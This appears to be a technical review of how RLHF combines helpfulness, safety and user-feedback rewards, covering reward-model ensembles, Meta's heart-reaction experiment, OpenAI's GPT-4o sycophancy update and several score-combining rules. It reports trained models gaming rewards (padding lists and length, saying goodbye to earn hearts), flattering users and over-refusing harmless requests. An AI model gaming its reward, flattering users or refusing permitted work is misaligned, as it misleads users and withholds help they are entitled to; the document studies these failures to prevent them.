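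Under this formula, true quality always rises with the proxy score, so noise of this kind slows progress but can't reverse it. The curve can fall only if errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data.

### What ensembles fix, and what they miss

A reward model for a second goal is a weak check against gaming the first, so the obvious defence is to use an ensemble of reward models for each goal. How well an ensemble works depends on how much its members' errors differ.

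Eisenstein and colleagues compared two ways of making the members different. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data, using different random seeds at both stages. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On test data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models, for example, averaged 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When each model picked the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining picked different responses more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, but they also overestimated the responses the others picked.

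The ensembles with different pretraining did better. In one summarisation test, best-of-k with the largest models beat the starting policy 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single model. On helpfulness, both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but they did not differ significantly from each other when a separate language model judged the best-of-k results. Pretraining five models is also expensive.

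Even the more varied ensembles did not stop every hack. After training on helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of the responses in the preference data. Annotators had not preferred lists, which were about as common in rejected responses as in preferred ones. Policies trained to summarise doubled the length of their summaries, and policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. In each case, all five ensemble members made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but can all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction when a response is far from the training data.

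Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more hopeful conclusion two months earlier in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated the gold-model design with open models, and in some runs flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. To combine the members' scores, they compared the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

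In the following invented example, one of five reward models greatly overrates a poor response, while all five agree on the score of a good one. The last column shows the average reward minus half the variance, the multiple that worked best for them.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor, but one model overrates it | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 4.2 | **1.6** | 0.8 | 0.75 |
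| Good | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** | **1.2** |

The mean still picks the poor response, and the two cautious rules pick the good one. In experiments using best-of-k with noisy labels, the mean also overoptimised, while the cautious rules did not, even at 12,500 samples per prompt. All three ensembles still had up to about 75% better gold scores than single models with noisy labels, and up to about 30% better with clean ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered final quality.

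Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules, and the mean usually ranked at or near the top. The data probably explain most of the disagreement. Randomly flipped labels create errors that ensemble members can learn differently, whereas human annotators have consistent habits that every member learns.

The cautious rules also don't apply directly when there are two goals instead of one. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model can disagree even when both are right, and the penalty for disagreement would then lower a response's score because the two goals conflict.

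An ensemble has to run every member on every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. This works only if the models start from the same pretrained network, because otherwise the averaged parameters don't form a working model. The models were trained on summaries, with a larger language model supplying the preferences. A policy trained on an average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging ten models delayed the fall in quality but did not raise peak quality.

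Ramé and colleagues give a simplified mathematical account of why averaging parameters helps. If each training run learns to use a feature of the text with probability p, an ordinary ensemble gives that feature a weight proportional to p, while a model with averaged parameters gives it a weight proportional to p². A feature that only 20% of runs learn therefore keeps 20% of its influence in the ensemble and 4% in the averaged model. A feature that every run learns keeps all its influence in both. They acknowledge that if every reward model relied on length, the averaged model would too.

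The judge was the same kind of AI labeller that had produced the training preferences, so the evaluation would not have counted the labeller's habits as errors. The models must also share their pretraining, so the method can't use differences in pretraining, the source of variety that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. None of these experiments used an ensemble for each goal in a combined helpfulness and harmlessness reward, so how much that would help is unknown.

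### Noticing the problem in time

Some signs of overoptimisation are easy to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues found the surge in lists by comparing the policy's answers with the preference data, and a developer could check length, refusals and referrals the same way. This check works only for features that someone has thought to measure. Wang and colleagues' method of grouping replies by topic depends less on guesswork, but it found the referral habit only because the policy had already become repetitive.

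Falling agreement between reward models is another sign of gaming. During training on summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues saw the models' rankings of the policy's responses diverge, most of all when the KL penalty was light and the models had different pretraining. Comparing the models can't reveal an error that they all share.

Judging the policy with a separate model helps only if that model makes different errors from the reward used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues judged with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a general-purpose language model not trained on them. The general-purpose model revealed more hacking.

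*InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences, leaving a compressed internal summary of each response. It then uses these summaries to calculate an indicator of overoptimisation, which was supported by tests on a wide range of datasets. But in Anthropic's red-team data, caution does predict which reply the workers marked as less harmful, so a filter of this kind would keep it.

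These checks all look for a policy that has drifted into errors during training. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves they measured might not hold for models that can.

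## What is known about combined rewards in deployed assistants?

The experiments on gaming a reward mostly used small models and automatic judges. Meta and OpenAI have both described what happened when they added user reactions to the rewards they already used to train large assistants, then released those assistants to the public.

### A third reward at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a third reward to Meta's helpfulness and safety rewards. Users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies get one.

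The researchers chose hearts because they seemed to go with long-term satisfaction. New users whose share of replies marked with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week, compared with 5% for a thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already enjoy chatbots may both give more hearts and come back more often.

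They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. It scores a new reply that got a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions in live tests.

The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias.

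Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At each step the model wrote four replies to a prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Meta then randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

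| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increases in hearts are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,100 and 1,280. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller increase and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, although Meta assigned users, not individual prompts, to versions. One user can give many hearts, so the intervals are probably too narrow, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

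Helpfulness fell by 0.07 and 0.25 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Han and colleagues describe these losses as 4% and 16%, but the percentages mean little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores keep their usual meaning, the larger loss implies that annotators would prefer the original version's replies to the most heart-driven version's about 56% of the time.

The safety results are less clear. Violations rose by more than a percentage point when the heart weight went from 0 to 0.1, but didn't rise further at 0.3. The researchers give no margin of error for these figures. They write in their introduction that they raised heart reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous given that helpfulness fell steadily.

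The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often give a heart to the last message of a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The assistant therefore learned to end conversations, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The version with the highest heart weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

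Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in that version. But most of the increase in "bye" had already occurred at a weight of 0.1, when its rate nearly tripled. In one of their examples from the 0.1 version, a user greets the assistant, and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day.

The reward model's average predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, and both figures lie within the confidence intervals for the real increases, so this was not ordinary overoptimisation. Users gave more hearts, but a heart is a poor measure of a good reply, and a more accurate reward model would not have fixed that.

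### Weights across prompts

It is easy to misread the weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 as a weighted average of three scores for the same reply. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning questions, the safety model scored replies to adversarial prompts, and the heart model scored replies to prompts from real users. The training objective therefore has roughly this form:

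0.7 · E₁[ r_help ] + 0.3 · E₂[ r_safe ] + v · E₃[ r_heart ] − KL penalty

Each E is an average over replies to a different set of prompts, and v is the weight on hearts. The weights set how much each task counts in training, like the mix of prompts that Bai and colleagues adjusted to make their 2022 assistant less evasive.

This design avoids some of the problems of averaging. Han and colleagues found it important to use prompts similar to those each reward model was trained on, so that no model scored unfamiliar kinds of conversation. Because only one model ranks the four replies, differences in the spread of scores between models can't affect which reply wins.

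The drawback is that one reward model's score cannot offset another's mistakes. Suppose a user says hello, and one reply asks how it can help while another says goodbye. In this invented example, the first scores 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.2 on hearts, and the second scores −1.0 and 0.8. In Meta's design, replies to prompts from the heart set get only a heart score, so the goodbye wins by 0.8 to 0.2. If both models scored both replies, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on hearts, the first reply would win by 0.76 to −0.46.

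Meta's design does not use the farewell's low helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest fixing this by rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They expect the helpfulness model to give a goodbye a high score at the natural end of a conversation and a low score when it comes too early, but they left testing this to future work.

The goals still affect each other because a single network learns all three tasks, and behavior learned on one set of prompts can appear in its replies to another. Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off to a fixed "optimization budget", in which effort used to increase hearts is not available for the other goals.

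They also found that hearts were positively correlated with helpfulness and negatively correlated with safety. Yet helpfulness declined more clearly than safety, the opposite of what these correlations would suggest. Correlations among ordinary replies may be a poor guide to the replies a policy produces after heavy training for hearts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a similar signal to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in an update that finished rolling out to all users on 25 April 2025. The update made the assistant noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the assistant's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

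*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two explanations of its April update, describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes meant to make better use of the assistant's memory of past conversations and of fresher data.

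OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it. OpenAI didn't publish the reward weights or define the primary signal, so readers can't tell whether that signal was a helpfulness score, a safety score or something else. OpenAI also released several changes together and didn't report how the model behaved with any one of them alone. The thumbs signal may have caused most of the problem, or it may have been a small change that mattered only because of the others.

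Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) goes beyond what OpenAI disclosed when it states that OpenAI "applied heavier weights" to user satisfaction. OpenAI said that it had added a signal and that the combined changes had weakened another, which could happen without anyone raising a weight. The brief's other criticism is better supported: by 30 July 2025, OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

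In its first and shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This might discourage empty flattery, but long-term satisfaction still measures what users like, and a person can be satisfied for months with an assistant that agrees with their mistaken beliefs.

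OpenAI released the update after its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by the *New York Times*, reports that one version did best in these trials because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic.

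Another reason the trials with users were a weak check is that OpenAI's measures in them include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn better ratings will tend to pass a test that counts ratings, whether or not its answers have improved. Meta's live test had the same limitation, since its main measure was the reaction that the new reward predicted. Meta noticed the damage because it also measured helpfulness, safety and specific habits such as saying goodbye.

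### How a new signal weakens the old ones

Both cases show that a new signal can change the relative influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In Meta's training, the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed fixed, but adding a heart weight of 0.3 reduced helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54% and safety's from 30% to 23%.

The same thing happens when several signals score one reply. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the existing reward scores a candid reply 0.8 points above a flattering one. If the two replies start out equally likely and λ = 0.5, training makes the candid one about 5 times as likely as the other. A developer then considers two changes, each of which shifts the score difference by 0.5 points in favor of the flattering reply.

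| Changes made | Candid reply's lead | Odds of candid to flattering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8 | 5 to 1 |
| Either change alone | 0.3 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Both changes | −0.2 | 1 to 1.5 |

These invented numbers show how a developer who tests each change separately can miss a problem. The candid reply is still more likely after either change alone, but the flattering reply is more likely after both. This fits OpenAI's account that its changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. The second change need not be a reward, because new data can also alter how often the starting model flatters people.

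In this example, the old reward contributes the same amount as before, but the new influences outweigh it. In many training methods, the old reward's contribution also shrinks. GRPO divides the summed scores by their standard deviation within each group of replies. If a developer adds a second signal with the same spread as the first and uncorrelated with it, the standard deviation of the sum grows by a factor of about 1.4, so each point of the old score counts for 71% as much. A limit on the total KL divergence has a similar effect, because the same amount of policy change must serve more goals.

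How much influence the existing signals lose depends on the new signal. One that gives nearly the same score to every reply changes almost nothing, and one that agrees with the existing signals can reinforce them. Meta and OpenAI both added signals that reward pleasing the user, so their choice of signal caused part of the trouble. Meta's evidence is stronger on this point because its three versions differed only in the heart weight.

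A reward signal used in only a small part of training can affect a model's behavior elsewhere. OpenAI found that a later series of its models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers, and traced this to training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to similar answers that didn't.

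The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that ChatGPT's Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of goblin mentions per response was almost 80 times that of all other modes combined, yet the habit spread to those modes. According to OpenAI, later training can reinforce a rewarded quirk of style, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as training data.

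OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the signal did not undo what earlier training had already passed on. *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the same fondness for goblins.

### What developers disclose

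DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published a much more complete recipe. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on responses ranked for helpfulness and another on responses ranked for harmlessness. They sorted general prompts into a helpfulness set of about 66,000 questions and a harmlessness set of 12,000, and scored each reply with the reward model for its set. As in Meta's study, no reply received both scores, so the researchers did not need to choose a weight.

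The trade-off still exists, but it now depends on how the developers sort the prompts and how many they put in each set. A request for a stranger's email address could belong to either. If it goes into the helpfulness set, the assistant learns to give whichever answer looks most useful, and the reward doesn't penalize the loss of privacy. In the harmlessness set, the assistant can learn to refuse without penalty. If training draws evenly on all the general prompts, about one in six comes from the harmlessness set, and that proportion partly determines how much harmlessness counts, as a weight would.

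Guo and colleagues add this general reward to a rule-based reward for reasoning and a language reward, which is the share of the model's reasoning that is in the right language. The sum has no weights, but that doesn't give the rewards equal influence. A reply that reasons entirely in the right language gets one more point from the language reward than a reply that reasons entirely in the wrong one. How much helpfulness that point can offset depends on the scale of the helpfulness scores.

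They also used the helpfulness and harmlessness models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final reinforcement-learning stage, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming. For tasks without a reliable reward, they relied on examples prepared by human annotators and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

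Even this short exposure seems to have had a large effect. During the final stage, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model compares answers to general requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. That stage included more training on reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to the two preference models alone.

Safety improved less. Guo and colleagues rate the model's own safety as moderate, similar to that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and say that safety becomes much better with a separate risk-control system. The finished product may therefore be more cautious than the model the reward produced, and someone who tests only the product can't tell how strongly its developers rewarded harmlessness.

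OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* does score helpfulness and safety on the same reply, but only for safety-related prompts, and it does not average the two scores. So none of these three recipes uses the simple average found in many experiments. Three examples, all from 2025, are too few to establish what the industry does. DeepSeek and Meta describe their recipes in enough detail for other researchers to copy much of the design. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has disclosed that the balance of signals changed, but not the size of any weight, the scale of any score or the prompts on which each signal applied.

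## Do other ways of combining the scores work better?

Most alternatives to averaging try to stop a very high score on one goal from making up for a low score on the other.

The two responses that tied under the plain sum are a useful test of other combining rules. The balanced response beats a reference response 90% of the time on each goal. The lopsided response beats it 99% of the time on helpfulness but only 45% on harmlessness. If an assistant has to be good on both goals, a combining rule should rank the balanced response higher.

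### Switching from one score to the other

For Llama 2, Meta used one score at a time:

R = r_safe if the prompt is tagged as risky or r_safe < 0.15

R = r_help otherwise

Both scores lie between 0 and 1 at this stage. Meta then converted the combined score R back to log-odds and whitened it. The rule has no weight because it uses only the safety score when the prompt or the response looks dangerous, and only the helpfulness score otherwise.

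On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. The other 45% would be scored on helpfulness alone unless someone had tagged the prompt. A higher threshold would normally catch more of them, but more safe responses would then be scored on safety instead of helpfulness.

The reward also jumps at the threshold. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.9, its reward stays at 2.20 in log-odds as its safety score falls from 0.99 to 0.16, but drops to −1.82 at a safety score of 0.14. Before whitening, and with λ = 1, that drop of 4.0 divides the response's odds against any other response by about 55. A small error in the safety score can therefore change the reward greatly near the threshold, but has no effect well above it.

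For unhelpful responses, the jump can give a higher reward to a response that is worse on both goals. A response that scores 0.05 on helpfulness and 0.20 on safety gets a reward of −2.94, while one that scores 0.04 and 0.14 gets −1.82. A weighted sum with positive weights always gives the higher reward to a response that is better on both goals.

Meta's evaluations compared its finished models with other assistants, which can't show whether switching worked better than a weighted sum would have.

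The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a newer switch without that fault. A classifier decides whether a response is unsafe and whether it is a refusal, and a reward model gives it a helpfulness score h:

R = min(−10, h) if the response or the reasoning behind it is unsafe

R = min(−5, h) if the response is a refusal

R = h otherwise

Taking the minimum ensures that an unsafe response never earns more than its helpfulness score. The Qwen team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this rule on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. They trained another copy with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. The table gives the results with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off. WildGuard is an open safety classifier that was not used in the reward.

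| | Before training | Safety reward only | Switching rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe responses, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe responses, judged by a larger Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins on a test of general requests | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

The safety-only reward taught the model to refuse almost everything, and the switching rule avoided that. But the two judges differ by almost 12 points on the switching rule, so some of the non-refusals counted as safe may be unsafe. With reasoning enabled, accuracy on a set of hard science questions also fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. The Qwen team did not compare the switching rule with a weighted sum, so the experiment mainly shows the value of penalising refusals.

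Other recent methods choose the reward model based on the prompt alone. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores replies to harmful prompts with a moderation service and replies to harmless or ambiguous ones with a general preference model. It reports a better trade-off between safety and refusals than using the preference model for every prompt. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses different reward models for harmful and benign prompts.

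These recipes, like DeepSeek's, depend on sorting prompts correctly, which can be difficult when wording obscures intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example involving OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent. The model gave full technical details when a request about firework ignition read like a physics exercise, but refused when a request for the same details was worded more suspiciously.

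### The probability of being good on both goals

Wang and colleagues start from what the trained assistant should do and work back to the reward. They want a policy that favours responses in proportion to their chance of being good, meaning preferred to a reference response:

π_target(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · P(good | x, y)^(1/λ)

Training on a reward R with a KL penalty of weight λ aims for a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(R/λ), where π₀ is the starting policy. If λ = 1 and R = log P(good | x, y), this is the policy one would get by sampling from π₀ and keeping only the good responses.

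Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of beating the reference is σ(r − ref), where ref is the reference response's score. If judgments on the two goals are independent given the prompt and response, the chance of being good on both is the product of two such probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

R = log σ(r_help − ref_help) + log σ(r_harm − ref_harm)

The balanced response scores log 0.81 = −0.21 and the lopsided one scores log 0.4455 = −0.81. With λ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response against the lopsided one by 1.8, whereas the plain sum leaves them unchanged.

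Each term rises almost linearly while a response is far below its reference, then flattens above it. Its slope is 1 − σ(r − ref), the chance that the response would lose to the reference. For the lopsided response, the slope is 0.55 on harmlessness and 0.01 on helpfulness, so a small gain in harmlessness counts 55 times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness. For the balanced response, the two gains count equally.

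The rule loses this advantage when a response is far below both references. Both terms are then nearly linear with a slope of 1, so helpfulness offsets harmlessness almost one for one, as in an ordinary sum.

Wang and colleagues see no clear meaning in adding weights to this sum. Changing the reference levels has a similar effect. In the example of the request for a stranger's email address, giving the address scores 2.0 on helpfulness and −1.5 on harmlessness, while declining scores −1.0 and 1.0. With both references at 0, declining has the higher combined score, at −1.63 against −1.83. Raising the helpfulness reference to 1.5 gives the higher combined score to giving the address, at −2.18 against −2.89, because more of its helpfulness now counts. Offering another way to reach the person scores higher than both options at either setting.

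Wang and colleagues trained each reward model on half of the comparisons for its goal, about 22,000 for helpfulness and 21,000 for harmlessness. To test the weighted sum fairly, they tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for the best one, which was 0.5 for best-of-k and 0.6 for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-k, their own rule used the median score of the starting policy's responses as the reference for both goals. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile because the best weighted sum had also favoured helpfulness. To avoid sampling many responses to every prompt during training, they built two models that predict the mean and standard deviation of the starting policy's scores for a prompt.

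Wang and colleagues counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting policy's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. Near the starting policy, where there is little reward hacking, they attribute the gain to the log-sigmoid sum requiring a response to be good on both goals. Further away, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap became much larger.

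The measure of success favours their rule because it counts how often a response meets a threshold on both goals, which is nearly what the rule maximises. A developer who would accept a small loss of harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness would need a different test. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

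To find out which part of the rule matters, they trained policies on helpfulness alone, using one half of the transformation at a time. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as theory predicts for a constant shift. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference gave worse results than the raw score. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, so a fixed reference of 0 may be far too low for one prompt, which flattens the reward too early, and far too high for another, which leaves the reward almost unchanged. They did not repeat this test with two goals.

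### Capping the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, found that the log-sigmoid did not prevent reward hacking when they trained on a single score. They propose a simpler transformation, Preference As Reward:

R = σ(r − ref)

This score is the predicted chance that people would prefer the response to a reference response. It is usually averaged over 10 reference responses, though using one worked about as well.

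The sigmoid keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make it hard for PPO's value model to predict scores, which leads to erratic updates. The sigmoid is also steepest when responses are about as good as the reference, as they are at the start of training. It flattens at high scores, where Fu and colleagues found reward hacking more likely.

They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared it with its starting version on a test of general requests. A separate language model judged the answers, and the win rates below are adjusted for length.

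| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data | Win rate at the best point in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All four are about equally good at their best points. The sigmoid's advantage is that quality does not collapse if training continues, even over a second pass. This helps when a developer can't tell exactly when to stop, but the sigmoid doesn't produce a better assistant than a raw-score run stopped in time.

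Fu and colleagues also tried GRPO, which has no value model, and saw no reward hacking even with the raw score. The sigmoid did only slightly better, late in training. Much of the collapse in the PPO runs may therefore come from the value model, and capping the reward probably matters less with GRPO.

Fu and colleagues' result for the log-sigmoid conflicts with Wang and colleagues', possibly because the two teams measured success differently. Wang and colleagues tried many KL penalties and compared policies at the same distance from the starting model, while Fu and colleagues compared policies after the same amount of training. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, so a very bad response can still produce the kind of extreme reward that destabilizes a value model.

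The sigmoid's lower limit is a disadvantage for harmlessness, however. If one response is 3 points below the reference and another is 6 points below, the raw scores differ by 3 and the log-sigmoids by 2.95, but the sigmoids differ by only 0.045. Training on the sigmoid therefore does little to favor a mildly harmful response over a disastrous one.

Fu and colleagues tested the sigmoid on one reward at a time. Adding the sigmoids of the two rewards would rank the balanced response above the lopsided one, by 1.80 to 1.44, but a high score on one goal could still make up for a low score on the other. A dangerous answer with probabilities of 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.02 on harmlessness would score 1.01, slightly more than the 1.00 for a refusal with 0.10 and 0.90. Adding the log-sigmoids would rank the refusal higher, by −2.41 to −3.92.

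### Making low harmlessness scores count for more

Maura-Rivero and colleagues borrow from economics the idea that each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last. Their Inada Reward Transformation, which takes its name from a set of conditions on utility functions, treats scores differently on either side of a threshold τ. In the version they recommend, a harmlessness score r becomes

ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ

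β · (r − τ) if r is at or below τ

with τ = 0 and β = 2. Low harmlessness scores therefore count double, while improvements above the threshold bring less and less. They add the result to the unchanged helpfulness score.

The recommended version fails the test with two responses because it puts no ceiling on helpfulness, so the lopsided response scores higher than the balanced one. With each score measured relative to its reference, the lopsided response gets 4.60 for helpfulness and loses 0.40 for harmlessness, a total of 4.19. The balanced response gets 2.20 and 1.16, a total of 3.36. If the developer transforms both scores, the balanced response totals 2.32 and the lopsided one 1.32. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe this version but do not report results for it.

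A language model compared answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on HH-RLHF with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the reward scores. The recommended version had a preference score of 0.61 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness, where a tie counts as half a win and 0.50 means the two models are equally good.

The baseline was a one-to-one sum with untuned weights. Doubling low harmlessness scores raises the effective weight on harmlessness, so some of the gain might come from that extra weight. They did tune their own transformation, choosing it from 24 settings on a validation set. Some of the other settings only add a constant to every harmlessness score, which shouldn't change the policy that training aims for.

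| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness preference | Helpfulness preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double below 0, logarithm above (recommended) | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Logarithm above 0 only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Double below 0 only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Add 10 to every score | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Add 1 to every score | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Subtract 5 from every score | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Adding 1 to every score moved the helpfulness preference from 0.50 to 0.63. Either training runs vary a lot by chance, or the constant affects how well the value model learns. In both cases, a helpfulness preference of 0.52 is not evidence about the transformation. The harmlessness result of 0.61 is higher than any constant shift produced, but it comes from the setting picked as best. Using a validation set does little to rule out luck, because the same trained models were assessed on both the validation and test prompts.

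The logarithm adds little in this table. Doubling low scores without the logarithm gave 0.57 and 0.59, a higher average than the recommended version. The plain sum was also a weak baseline. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, the model trained on the plain sum suggested none, wished the user a great day and added that it was not a doctor. A rule that does better than the plain sum may only be reducing reward hacking.

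The threshold of 0 has the same problem as the log-sigmoid without a reference. Raising the threshold from 0 to 5, with the other settings unchanged, cut the helpfulness preference from 0.52 to 0.17.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI introduced its safe-completion method with GPT-5, after using an earlier method called Rule-Based Rewards for GPT-4. The *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reward for prompts related to safety is

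R = h · s

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully follows OpenAI's content policy gets s = 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor violation gets something in between.

Multiplying the helpfulness score h by the safety score s makes the value of extra helpfulness depend on how safe the response is. Raising h by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward if s is 1, 0.05 if s is 0.5, and nothing if s is 0. Multiplication works only if both scales have a meaningful zero, so it can't use raw Bradley–Terry scores. With those, a response that scored −2 on both goals would get a reward of +4.

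If h and s are the probabilities that a response is good on each goal, multiplying them ranks responses in the same order as the log-sigmoid sum, which is the logarithm of the product. The balanced response scores higher, 0.81 to 0.45. The two rules differ in how strongly they penalise the worst responses, because the product can't fall below zero but its logarithm has no lower limit.

Multiplying the scores gives a zero reward if either is zero, so a safe but useless reply gets the same reward as a severe violation. OpenAI reduces this problem by training its helpfulness model to give a high score either for doing what the user asked or for helping indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. A good refusal can then get a high reward, but a bare "I can't help with that" gets very little even when refusing is right.

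Multiplying the scores also lets a high score partly make up for a middling one. An answer with minor violations that scores 0.6 on safety and 0.95 on helpfulness gets 0.57, while a fully safe answer that scores 0.5 on helpfulness gets 0.50. Whether the first answer should rank higher depends on what a safety score of 0.6 means.

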